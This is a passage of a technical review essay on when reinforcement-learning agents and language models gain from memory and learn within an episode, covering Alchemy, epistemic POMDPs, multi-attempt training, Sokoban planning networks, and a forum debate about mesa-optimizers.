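An agent that can't see the chemistry could therefore lose as little as 4 points, about 1% of the score, if it kept an exact belief. The player with the exact belief plans only to the end of the current trial, so the best possible score may be slightly higher. The trained agent had a memory and a strong reason to use it, yet its score was less than a tenth of the way from that of a player choosing potions at random to that of the player with the exact belief. It did no better in a simplified version without vision and movement. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is working out the hidden structure of the chemistry. The argument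 correctly implies that memory can greatly improve the score in this game, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy that benefits from memory.

### Removing one condition at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked which conditions an agent needs in order to explore when its only goal is reward. They proposed that the same task must recur, the agent must remember past attempts, and training must give credit for rewards that come much later. They then removed each condition in turn. Their agent was a language model with three billion parameters, adapted to estimate the value of each action. It either chose among three levers or navigated a small frozen lake, a grid with holes where it had to find a short route to a goal.

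They call each pull of a lever, or each walk across the lake, an episode, and they call a run of episodes with the same task a block. In this report, "episode" means what they call a block. In the following table, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of a player who knows the task.

| Condition removed | Three levers | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 attempts per task on average) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
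| Recurrence (one attempt per task) | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory (shortest window tested) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Credit for later attempts | about the same | 0.41 |

The first removal gives the agent only one attempt at each hidden task, so memory can't help, and its score was indeed indistinguishable from that of random play. Scores rose steadily as tasks lasted longer, reaching 0.33 with an average of 3 attempts and 0.51 with an average of 10.

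Removing memory had the same effect. How much memory the agent needed depended on the problem. With the levers, it still scored 0.55 with a window of 64 tokens (the units of text in which the model received its history), and its score collapsed only at 32. On the lake, where each attempt takes many steps, it scored only 0.12 with 256 tokens. With the levers, the agent scored lower with 1,024 tokens (0.70) than with 256 (0.79), even though the window was longer. More memory can't lower the best achievable return, so if that difference is real, it comes from training.

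For the third removal, Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to maximize only the reward from the current attempt. Surprisingly, it kept exploring in the lever task and lost no appreciable reward. They suggest that the model's estimates of a lever's value vary almost at random when there is little evidence and become steadier as evidence accumulates. Choosing the highest of several such estimates would be similar to Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the current belief. In support of this, the agent's choices were varied at first and later became more predictable. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism.

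Another, simpler reason to expect some exploration from a short-sighted agent is that the greedy choice of lever often provides information anyway. Suppose each lever's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any pulls, every lever has an expected payout of 1/2. One miss lowers that lever's expected payout to 1/3, so an agent that cares only about its next pull will try a different lever. It goes wrong mainly when a lucky early payout keeps it at a mediocre lever while a better one remains untried.

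Caring about later rewards becomes essential when the agent has to give up immediate reward to get information. In the room with ten levers and a switch, a short-sighted agent would never press the switch, because pressing it earns nothing on that pull. It would try the levers one by one and earn 5.5 instead of 9. The lake is probably an intermediate case. The agent can find the goal by chance while trying to reach it on the current attempt, but looking for a shorter route may reduce its reward on that attempt and help only on later ones.

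The set-up may also have made exploration easier, because the agents may not have had to collect all their evidence themselves. They learned entirely from records of random play, and each test began with one such record already in the model's window.

### The missing experiment

Rentschler and Roberts didn't test what happens when the agent knows its task, which is the condition that matters most to the first half of the argument. Testing this would mean training the same agent with a memory twice, once with the task shown and once with it hidden, then freezing the weights and checking in each case whether its behaviour still changes in response to evidence about the task. No published study seems to do all of this, although several come close.

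CARL tests agents with the task visible and with it hidden, but those agents make little use of the past. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) studies agents with memory. It introduces pairs of Atari-style games that differ only in whether the agent sees the full state, along with tools that show which past moments influence an agent's decisions. However, the hidden part of the state need not be a task that stays the same for the whole episode.

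Alchemy is probably the nearest match. Wang and colleagues tested the standard agent alongside versions that received the chemistry, or the exact belief about it, as an extra input. They wanted to find out why the agent played badly, not whether an agent that is told the chemistry stops learning about it. But they also measured how the number of potions used changed between the first trial and the tenth. An agent that treats the chemistry as known should show no change, so this measurement would help to answer the latter question.

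## Why might an agent that sees its task still need to adapt?

A visible cue is useful only to an agent that knows what it means. Suppose the lit room has a sign with a symbol on it instead of a lamp. Each symbol always stands for the same lever, and the sign stays up for all ten pulls, so the observation determines which lever pays. The agent learned the meaning of 200 symbols in training. If it now meets a new one, it can see the sign but doesn't know which lever pays, just as in the dark room.

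This is consistent with the proof for visible tasks, because some reactive policy earns 10 on every symbol, including the new one. But many policies earn 10 on the 200 training symbols and differ on the rest, and the training data aren't enough to determine which is right.

The agent may still guess its task well, for instance if the new symbol resembles a familiar one. The symbol is then like the lamp that is usually right, and the agent should follow its guess but switch if the first pull fails. On the training symbols, though, the guess is never wrong, so training on them doesn't teach the agent to switch.

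### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues call this kind of problem an epistemic POMDP because the agent lacks knowledge rather than observations. Their example is a robot zookeeper that trains in some zoos and then must find the otters in a new one. It is given a picture of a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live. It can also ignore the map and look through the windows of all the habitats, which works 95% of the time in any zoo.

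In the training zoos, using the map is better than peeking because the robot can learn to read those maps perfectly, so standard training produces a map reader. To beat a peeking robot in a new zoo, the map reader must be able to read more than 95% of unfamiliar maps. If it can read only 80% of them, it should have learned to peek, even though peeking was the worse choice in every training zoo. Pressing the switch in the room with ten levers is a similar case.

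To state this formally, let $M$ be a complete description of how the world works, covering the rewards and transitions for every context $c$. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ rule out some descriptions and leave others possible, with probabilities $\Pr(M \mid \mathcal{D})$. In the epistemic POMDP, the environment draws one $M$ from these probabilities at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed. The agent sees $s$ and $c$ but not $M$. This is the hidden-task problem again, with $M$ as the hidden part, so the agent needs a belief over $M$:

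$$b_t(M) = \Pr(M \mid \mathcal{D}, h_t)$$

and the best policy is generally a function of $s$, $c$ and $b$. The context $c$ is visible, but what it implies about the rewards isn't.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP, because both are averages of the same returns over the same distribution of $M$. The proof assumes that the real world was drawn from the prior behind $\Pr(M \mid \mathcal{D})$, but nobody can write down such a prior for, say, all the ways a picture might determine the right action. We therefore know from the result what kind of problem the agent faces, but not how to compute the solution.

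Only one $M$ is real, and the random draw represents the agent's uncertainty about which one it is. What the agent learns about $M$ in one episode would therefore help it in the next. Ghosh and colleagues exclude this benefit by scoring the agent on a single test episode.

### Repeating a wrong guess

A guessing game built from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories, tests the idea. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode without penalty. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent must guess again with the same picture in view. Episodes last at most 20 steps.

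The picture determines the category, so the optimal policy is reactive and always names it correctly. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the best. On new pictures, the agent either got the category right at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out, because it saw the same picture at every step.

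Poor exploration during training doesn't explain this, because the researchers gave the agent the result of every possible guess for every training picture before training began. They also tried two variants that did as well as the original agent on the training pictures and better on new ones. One started guessing at random after a wrong first guess, and the other went through the categories from most to least likely.

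Suppose the agents name 90% of new pictures correctly on the first guess. An agent that repeats itself makes 20 wrong guesses on each of the remaining 10%, an average of 2 per picture. Guessing at random after the first failure lowers the average to about 0.9. An agent that works through the categories, and usually finds the right one on its second guess, averages little more than 0.1 wrong guesses per picture.

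Suppose that, given the training data, a picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36, and there is no limit on guesses. An agent with memory guesses "shirt" first and, if that is wrong, "coat", so it makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory faces the same problem as the one searching two drawers for a key, so the square-root rule is again the best. The square roots of 0.64 and 0.36 are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess "shirt" with probability 4/7 each time. It then needs $\frac{0.64}{4/7} + \frac{0.36}{3/7} = 1.96$ guesses on average, including the final correct one, so it makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

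| Rule | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Most likely label first, then the other | 0.36 |
| Memoryless, square-root rule | 0.96 |
| Memoryless, coin toss | 1 |
| Always the most likely label | no finite average |

The fixed guess has no finite average because 36% of the time it never succeeds. With a limit of 20 guesses, it would average 7.2 wrong ones. Randomizing avoids this disaster, but even the best way of randomizing is hardly better than tossing a coin. Most of the remaining improvement requires the agent to know that it has already said "shirt". (As with the drawers, a visible count of the attempts so far would do just as well.)

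If the agent had only one guess per picture, its best choice would be the most likely label, and memory would be useless. This is ordinary image classification, where a system can do well without representing its uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues' main point is that this is no longer true when an agent has to deal with the results of its first guess.

### Two hundred levels of a video game

Procgen is a set of simple video games in which a program generates every level. The agent sees the screen as a small picture and chooses among 15 actions. Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels each of Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, then tested them on the full range of levels.

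Their method, LEEP, trains four policies, each on a different random sample of the 200 levels, and penalizes each policy for differing from a combination of all four. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If three policies always choose "left" and one always chooses "right", the combined policy chooses each half the time. A plain average would choose left 75% of the time, and the best memoryless policy in the guessing game with 75% odds on left would choose it about 63% of the time. The combined policy should therefore act randomly only where the four disagree.

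LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard training algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish, the two did equally well, though LEEP's results varied less between training runs. With only 50 training levels of Maze, the PPO agent's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained, random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this. The PPO agent already had a bonus for random behaviour, so encouraging randomness wasn't enough to prevent the drop. Replacing LEEP's combination rule with a plain average made it perform worse in Maze.

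However, the theory behind LEEP covers only memoryless policies. LEEP's results are good evidence that an agent should account for its uncertainty about new levels, but they don't measure how much more an agent could gain by learning about a level while playing it.

### When does the problem disappear?

Training in more contexts helps because each one rules out some possible mappings from observation to best action. A robot trained in enough zoos learns to read any map. In the room with the sign, the benefit of memory shrinks to zero as the agent gets closer to reading new symbols perfectly. As with the lamp, though, even a small error rate can matter in long episodes.

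The agent also doesn't need to adapt if one policy is optimal under every remaining possibility, for example if the agent knows which lever a new symbol stands for but not how much reward that lever gives. The policy has to be optimal under all of these possibilities, or at least all that matter, because an action that is right in 99% of episodes can still be disastrous in the rest.

### When the prompt settles the answer

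A language model is in a similar situation when someone asks it a mathematics question. The prompt is its first observation and determines the correct answer, but the model may be unable to identify it. If its first answer is wrong, it should try a different one.

Models often repeat a wrong answer when asked to try again. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions in one turn. They gave it five turns at each question and asked it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed all five times, it gave the same answer every time. That figure overstates how often models repeat themselves, because a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer will always fail all five times. But the researchers also compared several published models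 before and after reinforcement learning, and all of them gave a smaller share of distinct answers afterwards. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 38% to 15%.

Unlike the DQN agent, these models had the memory they needed, since they could see their earlier answers, but they made little use of it. Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to training that concentrates probability on one answer. If a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, two independent answers will agree at least 90% of the time. Feedback could change that, but a model trained only on single-turn tasks has never been rewarded for responding to feedback.

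Training on several turns raised accuracy over repeated attempts by up to 14% compared with independent answers from a model trained on single turns, so the improvement came from more than having extra chances. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar contrast, in which a model trained on single answers improved only from 42.3% to 43.2% when it could try again.

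### Is backtracking worth it?

A model can also change its approach within a single answer by abandoning one line of reasoning and starting another. Zhang and colleagues explain when this should help. Their Theorem 4.1 is the result described earlier, that an agent which knows its MDP has no reason to backtrack. Theorem 4.2 covers an agent that doesn't yet know which of several possible MDPs it faces. In its example, the agent searches a tree for a reward, and the adaptive policy earns 1 while the Markov policy earns 1/4.

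That comparison overstates the advantage of memory, because the proof gives the Markov policy only one descent through the tree, even though the agent may return to the top. Suppose the tree has four leaves, each equally likely to hold the reward, and the agent can return to the top without penalty. A policy that always takes the same path has a one-in-four chance of finding the reward, however many times it descends. But a memoryless policy that tosses a coin at every fork has a one-in-four chance on each descent, so it eventually finds the reward. It needs 4 descents on average, while an agent that remembers which leaves it has tried needs 2.5. Within four descents, the random policy succeeds 68% of the time and the agent with memory always succeeds.

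If the agent can go back without penalty and has unlimited time, a randomized memoryless policy also earns 1, as in Ghosh and colleagues' deeper tree. The gap between 1/4 and 1 holds for a deterministic policy, the kind that Zhang and colleagues say conventional training is meant to produce.

Applying the theorem to language models raises a more basic difficulty. In the tree, going back to the top returns the agent to a state it has been in before, so a Markov policy can't take the failed attempt into account. But when Zhang and colleagues turn to language models, the state is the whole text so far. A model that writes a wrong solution, rejects it and starts again is in a new state, because the failed attempt is still in the text. Since the state contains the history, every history-dependent policy is also a Markov policy, and the best Markov policy can't be worse than the best adaptive one.

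So conventional training doesn't prevent a language model from learning to backtrack, but it may give the model no reason to. The revised abstract by Zhang and colleagues emphasizes this more, explaining that a conventionally trained policy has no incentive to add context to a state that is otherwise the same. If the model has mastered its training questions, its first attempts at them are correct, so knowing how to recover from a wrong attempt brings no extra reward. The abstract also specifies that the probabilities over MDPs come from the training data, which makes the theory closely related to the epistemic POMDP.

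Zhang and colleagues' method, BARL, trains the model to maximize its expected return across the MDPs that remain possible, so that it learns to change strategy when the results suggest the current one is wrong. On both synthetic problems and mathematics questions, BARL did better than conventional reinforcement learning and used fewer tokens. The lower token count makes it unlikely that the model improved simply by writing more, and is what one would expect if the model backtracks at the right moments instead of more often.

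### When does training teach a model to switch?

In practice, a model has rarely mastered all its training questions in advance, and models do learn to correct themselves under conventional reinforcement learning. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) study how often switching has to succeed before models learn it in training. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had learned beforehand.

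In the games, a model has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest, with two tools to choose from. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. Both cases look the same at first, which makes this a hidden task in the full sense. If the rule changes in 5% of games, then after $k$ failures of the key the probability that it has changed is

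$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching is better above about 44%, so the model should try the key twice and then use the hammer.

The models first learned to imitate a scripted player that switched with exactly these probabilities. They matched it closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models' choices became more decisive in both cases, which is consistent with the belief equations, because an agent maximizes reward by taking the better action every time rather than in proportion to its probability.

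But when the scripted player's games had contained a timely switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The models even became less likely to switch, because the key kept earning rewards.

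Across 400 runs, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict success from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Half the runs learned to switch when about 35 such groups were expected over all of training, and nine in ten did when about 80 were expected. Even when the switch was rare, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much training. Most runs learned to switch for either all nine tested obstacles or none, which suggests that they were learning a general rule about what to do after a failure.

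In the guessing game, an agent that names every training picture correctly at the first attempt never produces a group in which switching wins. More of the same training wouldn't help the agent, however much memory it had. It would need training problems that it sometimes gets wrong, and more than one attempt at each.

### Three attempts at the same problem

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training. The agent, a four-billion-parameter language model, gets up to three attempts at the same problem, always from the same starting position. After each failure, it writes a reflection to read during the next attempt. Training gives the early attempts some credit for later success. The conventionally trained agents practised single attempts, with the same total number of attempts per update.

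Three of the four environments hide something from the agent. MineSweeper hides the positions of three mines on a small board. Webshop, a simulated online shop, hides the products and their details until the agent searches and opens pages. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, the agent may have to search for the objects it needs because they can be out of view. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the whole board is visible and the prompt gives the rules.

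The table compares success rates in three of the environments with those of the strongest conventional method:

| Environment | Hidden | Conventional: one attempt | Conventional: up to three | Multi-attempt: one attempt | Multi-attempt: up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | nothing | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | mines | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | products | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

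In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agents with multi-attempt training did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect if they spent part of the first attempt gathering information. In ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on two kinds of chore that were missing from training. Success rose from 58% to 81% on one and from 36% to 50% on the other.

The conventional agents in the table couldn't see their earlier attempts, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. When they could, their success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% in Webshop. Memory alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference, and the agents also had to learn how to use it.

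Sokoban is the odd case, because a failed attempt reveals nothing about the board that a perfect planner couldn't have worked out from the start. The agent is uncertain because it hasn't thought far enough ahead, so more computation might resolve the uncertainty as well as more evidence would. Comparing what agents kept in memory gives some support to this. In Webshop, agents that kept only a record of their earlier attempts did about as well as those that also kept their reflections, at about 89%. In Sokoban, agents with only the record scored 34.8%, lower than both the 55.9% with reflections and the result of conventional training.

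Results were similar for a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B. After multi-attempt training, its success rate in MineSweeper rose by 18 percentage points between the first attempt and the third. In Sokoban, the rise was less than 3 points, although the training had made the model much better at the first attempt.

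## Can memory help when nothing is hidden?

Memory can help an agent in Sokoban even though the whole board is visible. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before each move, and memory lets it continue an unfinished calculation on the next move.

Suppose the lit room has a sign with four random digits instead of a lamp. The left lever pays if the sum of the digits is odd, and the right lever pays if it is even. The agent knows this rule and can see the sign for all ten pulls, but it doesn't see its payouts until the end. Finding the sum takes three additions. If the agent can do only one addition before each pull and has no memory, it starts over every time and never gets past the sum of two digits. That doesn't show whether the total is odd or even, so the agent earns 5 on average. An agent with memory can build on its earlier additions and has the total in time for the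 third pull. It guesses on the first two pulls and is right on the other eight, so it earns 9 on average.

| Additions before each pull | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This is consistent with the result for visible tasks, which doesn't account for the computation a policy requires. The reactive rule "pull left if the total is odd" earns 10, but an agent limited to one addition per pull can't carry it out. Derman and Strauch's construction still turns the policy with memory into an equally good one without memory, but the new policy has to do three additions on the third pull to get the total.

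The agent isn't learning about its task either. The digits determine which lever gives the reward, so the agent's evidence justifies certainty before the first pull, and this never changes. (Bayes' rule doesn't account for the time needed to work out what an observation implies.) The agent's behaviour changes on the third pull because it has finished a sum, not because it has received new evidence.

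### Information or computation?

Stored information about the task changes what the best action is, given the current observation. Stored computation only helps the agent find that action. To make this testable, let $A^*(h)$ be the set of actions that are optimal after history $h$ for an agent with unlimited computation. Stored information can raise the return only if, for some observation $o$,

$$\bigcap_{h \text{ ending in } o} A^*(h) = \varnothing$$

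which means that no single action is optimal after every possible history that ends in $o$. The dark room meets this condition, but the room with the four digits doesn't, because the sign determines the best lever whatever came before.

Sokoban doesn't meet it either, at least for practical purposes. The player can push the four boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner can make the level impossible. The board shows everything that affects the rest of the game except how many moves remain. That seldom matters, because levels typically take about 30 moves and the limit is around 120. A solver could therefore work out the best move from the board alone.

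*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) draws much the same distinction. It adds a "thought state" to an ordinary MDP. The agent can change this state through actions that give no reward and leave the environment unchanged. An optimal policy never takes these actions, because thinking for $k$ steps before acting would make its return $\gamma^k$ times what it could get by taking the same action at once. But an agent whose policy isn't yet optimal can gain by thinking if its existing policy does better from the new thought state.

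In the paper's example, an agent in a corridor starts with a policy of walking away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it first switches to the better thought state. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without thinking. This agent can stop needing to think because it has room to store the right action for every situation. A network that can't fit the whole calculation into one step still needs to think.

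Hanna and Corrado also asked 11 language models to add five four-digit numbers. Given only the question, no model was right more than 7.2% of the time. When the prompt also included the correct partial sums, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The partial sums left the models only the last addition to do, although the researchers describe this as forcing the models to think. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a stored calculation is useful than that the models can produce one.

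### Plans that carry over from move to move

The main evidence that trained agents store computation comes from a recurrent network called DRC. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained it on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning algorithm. Its three layers run three times before each move, and its internal state carries over from one move to the next. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of ordinary levels, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network. Guez and colleagues point out that a feedforward network could in principle do the same calculations in a single step, but it can't save partial results for later.

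Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in the state of such a network. For each square of the board, they could use a linear formula to predict from the network's activity whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another formula did the same for the agent's route. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, these plans became more accurate, although the board hadn't changed.

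The plans also drive the agent's actions. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. With random alterations of the same size, it did so in about 30% of cases. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

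In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave the network six "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which it saw the same board repeatedly and its moves had no effect. The extra time raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. It solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

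The agent also sometimes gives itself more time to compute before an irreversible move by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a two-step circle loses 0.2, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus for finishing by more than 2 percentage points. A perfect player would never do this. A reactive agent couldn't benefit from it either, because the board is the same at the end of the circle as at the start, and if the agent always made the same move on the same board, it would circle forever.

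Several findings suggest that most circles aren't mistakes, though some could be. The agent's plan, scored out of 100 on how well it predicts the agent's later moves, improves by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. The plans are also worse than usual when a circle begins. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the circles that would have begun in the first five moves. And when Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it stood still instead of completing many of its circles.

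Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later tested directly whether the network depends on what it stored earlier. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as holding planned moves, erased the stored contents of these channels, and had the network recompute them from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

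This drop measures how much the network relies on its stored plan, which may be more than the puzzle requires. A feedforward network in the 2024 study, trained without memory, solved 59.4% of medium levels, far more than DRC could still solve after the erasure. A useful further test would be to erase the plan and then give the network several thinking steps. If the channels hold only computation, the network should be able to rebuild the plan, because the board is still in view. Extra thinking steps would not help an agent whose memory of the lamp flash had been erased, because the dark room no longer shows which lever was lit.

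### Does more computation per step close the gap?

If memory only carries computation, its advantage should disappear once the memoryless network can do enough computation before each move. In the dark room, by contrast, the gap stays at 4.5 no matter how large the network is. A gap that closes is strong evidence that memory was carrying computation, but a gap may stay open only because the network is too small or poorly trained. With the four digits, going from one addition to two widened the gap slightly before a third closed it.

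Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues come closest to running this test in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026). They trained Sokoban agents that either carried their state from move to move or reset it every time, with roughly the same computation per move. At each of three computation budgets, they tried different mixes of more layers, which work in sequence, and larger layers, which do more in parallel. The table shows the best results. Judging by the layer sizes, the large budget was nearly 60 times the small one.

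| Budget per move | Solved, state carried | Solved, state reset | Difference in return | Layers, carried | Layers, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92.7% | 74.6% | 3.3 | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 96.7% | 86.7% | 1.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Large | 98.7% | 93.0% | 0.8 | 4 | 16 |

The agents that carried their state did better at every budget and needed fewer layers. Their advantage in return shrank by about three quarters as the budget grew, which is what one would expect if memory was carrying over computation. But some of that advantage remained, and the relative gap in failure rates grew. The agents that reset their state failed 3.5 times as often as the others at the small budget and 5.4 times as often at the large one.

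The memoryless agents' main limitation was too little sequential computation. With a single layer, they solved only 3% to 5% of levels at any budget, presumably because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares and so can't trace a route across the board, however large the layer is. Single-layer agents that carried their state solved 86% to 96%, since they could extend a plan a little further with every move. Anokhin and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared a two-layer and a four-layer agent, both with memory. The two-layer agent's plans were less complete at first but caught up within a few moves, and the two agents solved almost the same share of levels.

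These results are not conclusive. At the large budget, the memoryless agents still improved slightly from 8 to 16 layers, and Anokhin and colleagues did not try more than 16. The type of layer they used may also favour agents that carry their state. However, agents built with a simpler type also needed less depth when they carried state, even though the only difference was one extra connection from the previous move.

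Training time is probably a bigger problem. Anokhin and colleagues trained for 50 million steps, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion in their 2024 study. There, DRC's lead over the feedforward network on ordinary levels shrank from 7.6 percentage points after 100 million steps to 1.4 at the end, when the two solved 99.3% and 97.9%. Some of the advantage in the shorter experiment may therefore come from learning faster. (The two networks in the longer study didn't have matched computation, so it can't settle the question alone.)

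On medium levels, DRC still led by 17 points after 2 billion steps. But this lead exaggerates the value of memory, because Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a memoryless agent had failed. They trained a small network that reset its state at every step, which solved about 95% of easy levels, and then kept only new levels that it failed ten times in a row.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by training memoryless networks of increasing depth to imitate optimal solutions, which would remove the difficulty of reinforcement learning from the comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues have published such solutions for many Sokoban levels, and researchers could choose among these levels without reference to any agent's failures. If the deepest networks matched the agents with memory, the advantage of memory in Sokoban would come from computation alone.

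## Does the argument predict whether training produces a learning algorithm inside the agent?

Memory can hold evidence about a hidden task or a half-finished calculation, so an agent that uses its memory isn't necessarily learning. In 2020, people argued online about what to conclude from such an agent. Adam Scholl had written the forum post reporting Matt Botvinick's three conditions for learning to emerge (a memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks). In the lever experiments by Botvinick's group at DeepMind, recurrent networks learned to run a reinforcement learning algorithm that nobody had designed. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training readily produces mesa-optimizers, and found it alarming.

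Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory already implied the result. The agent doesn't know which lever is better, so a good policy has to depend on earlier payouts, and reinforcement learning usually finds a good policy for such a simple problem. Shah didn't mind calling that policy a learning algorithm, but objected to readers treating the result as news. Shah also argued that it was almost no evidence of a search algorithm in the weights, because good behaviour doesn't reveal how a network produces it.

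Scholl answered that the DeepMind researchers, most of whom had published on machine learning, were surprised by the result. One of their experiments seemed to show that the network planned ahead, and Scholl found it hard to imagine how the maze-solving agent in the RL² paper could find its target without some kind of search. Scholl also gave weight to Botvinick's theory that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to run a learning algorithm in much the same way. Shah conceded that the researchers' surprise was evidence against the claim that the result was obvious, but did not concede that the result was evidence of search.

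Shah was right about whether the agent would learn. No reactive policy earns more than 5 on average in the dark room, so if a network averages 9 there, it must be using the payouts it has received, whatever its internal mechanism. The same theory explains why a network in the lit room earns nothing extra by learning, even though that network meets all three of Botvinick's conditions.

Another participant, Vaniver, distinguished between locating a task and learning one, either of which an agent might do after training. An agent locates its task if it already knows what to do in each of many tasks and only has to find out which one it has. It learns a task if it gains an ability that training didn't give it. The lever experiments are examples of locating. The difference matters for safety if a developer is relying on an agent's inability to do something, because an agent that learns new tasks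 may learn to do it later. Vaniver added that there is no sharp line between the two, partly because both can involve revising a belief, which may cover two known tasks or a vast range of possible ones.

### Four ordinary conditions

In a 2023 post, Conjecture argues that reinforcement learning normally produces agents that learn within the episode. It lists four conditions: the agent's observations must correlate with reward, they must also correlate with its past actions, the agent must have a memory, and it must train on a distribution of tasks. The agent can then judge whether its actions brought it closer to reward and gradually work out which task it has.

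All four ingredients can be present even when the agent can see which task it faces. Suppose the agent is a recurrent network, and a screen in the lit room shows it its last pull and payout. Following the lamp still earns 10, and seeing the payouts doesn't help the agent earn more. The post calls the ingredients "required", but it also argues that this kind of learning is almost inevitable because they are so common. That would follow only if the ingredients were sufficient. The list needs a fifth condition, which is that something affecting the best action is hidden and the agent can find out about it in time to benefit.

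The post's own examples show why this matters. It argues that even a single maze is a distribution of tasks, for instance because the agent starts in a random place. But if the agent can see where it is, it only needs to know which way to go from each square. In a maze with 50 squares, a list of 50 directions is enough, wherever the agent starts. Memory becomes useful if some squares look alike and the agent has to work out which one it is on. The post also mentions random variation in the agent's initial memory and in its choice of actions. Neither affects the way to the exit from a given square, so the best policy can ignore both. (The post itself calls this part of the argument "somewhat pedantic".)

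Most realistic settings, however, do hide something from the agent. A household robot may know that it has to fetch a cup, but not which cupboard the cup is in or how slippery it is. A label that identifies the task exactly also doesn't help an agent that can't interpret it. Conjecture's conclusion is therefore probably right for most agents that people will want to use, but mainly because those agents can't see everything they need to know. The number of tasks alone doesn't determine how useful learning is, since with the same two levers, memory becomes less useful as the lamp becomes more reliable.

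What is hidden must also vary between episodes, or training can store it in the weights. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, N. Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid world in which the agent sees the whole map and the object it has to make, but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects never change, so the agent can learn them during training. Combining the wrong objects ends the episode, so the agent has no time to use what it learned from the mistake.

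When Seth and colleagues switched these agents to new tasks and kept updating their weights, the agents that had trained on more varied tasks started closer to their previous success rate. Diverse training can therefore improve performance on new tasks without giving the agent a reason to learn within the episode. Over a sequence of ten sets of tasks, however, too much diversity made the agents level off at lower success rates on new tasks.

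### When several policies are equally good

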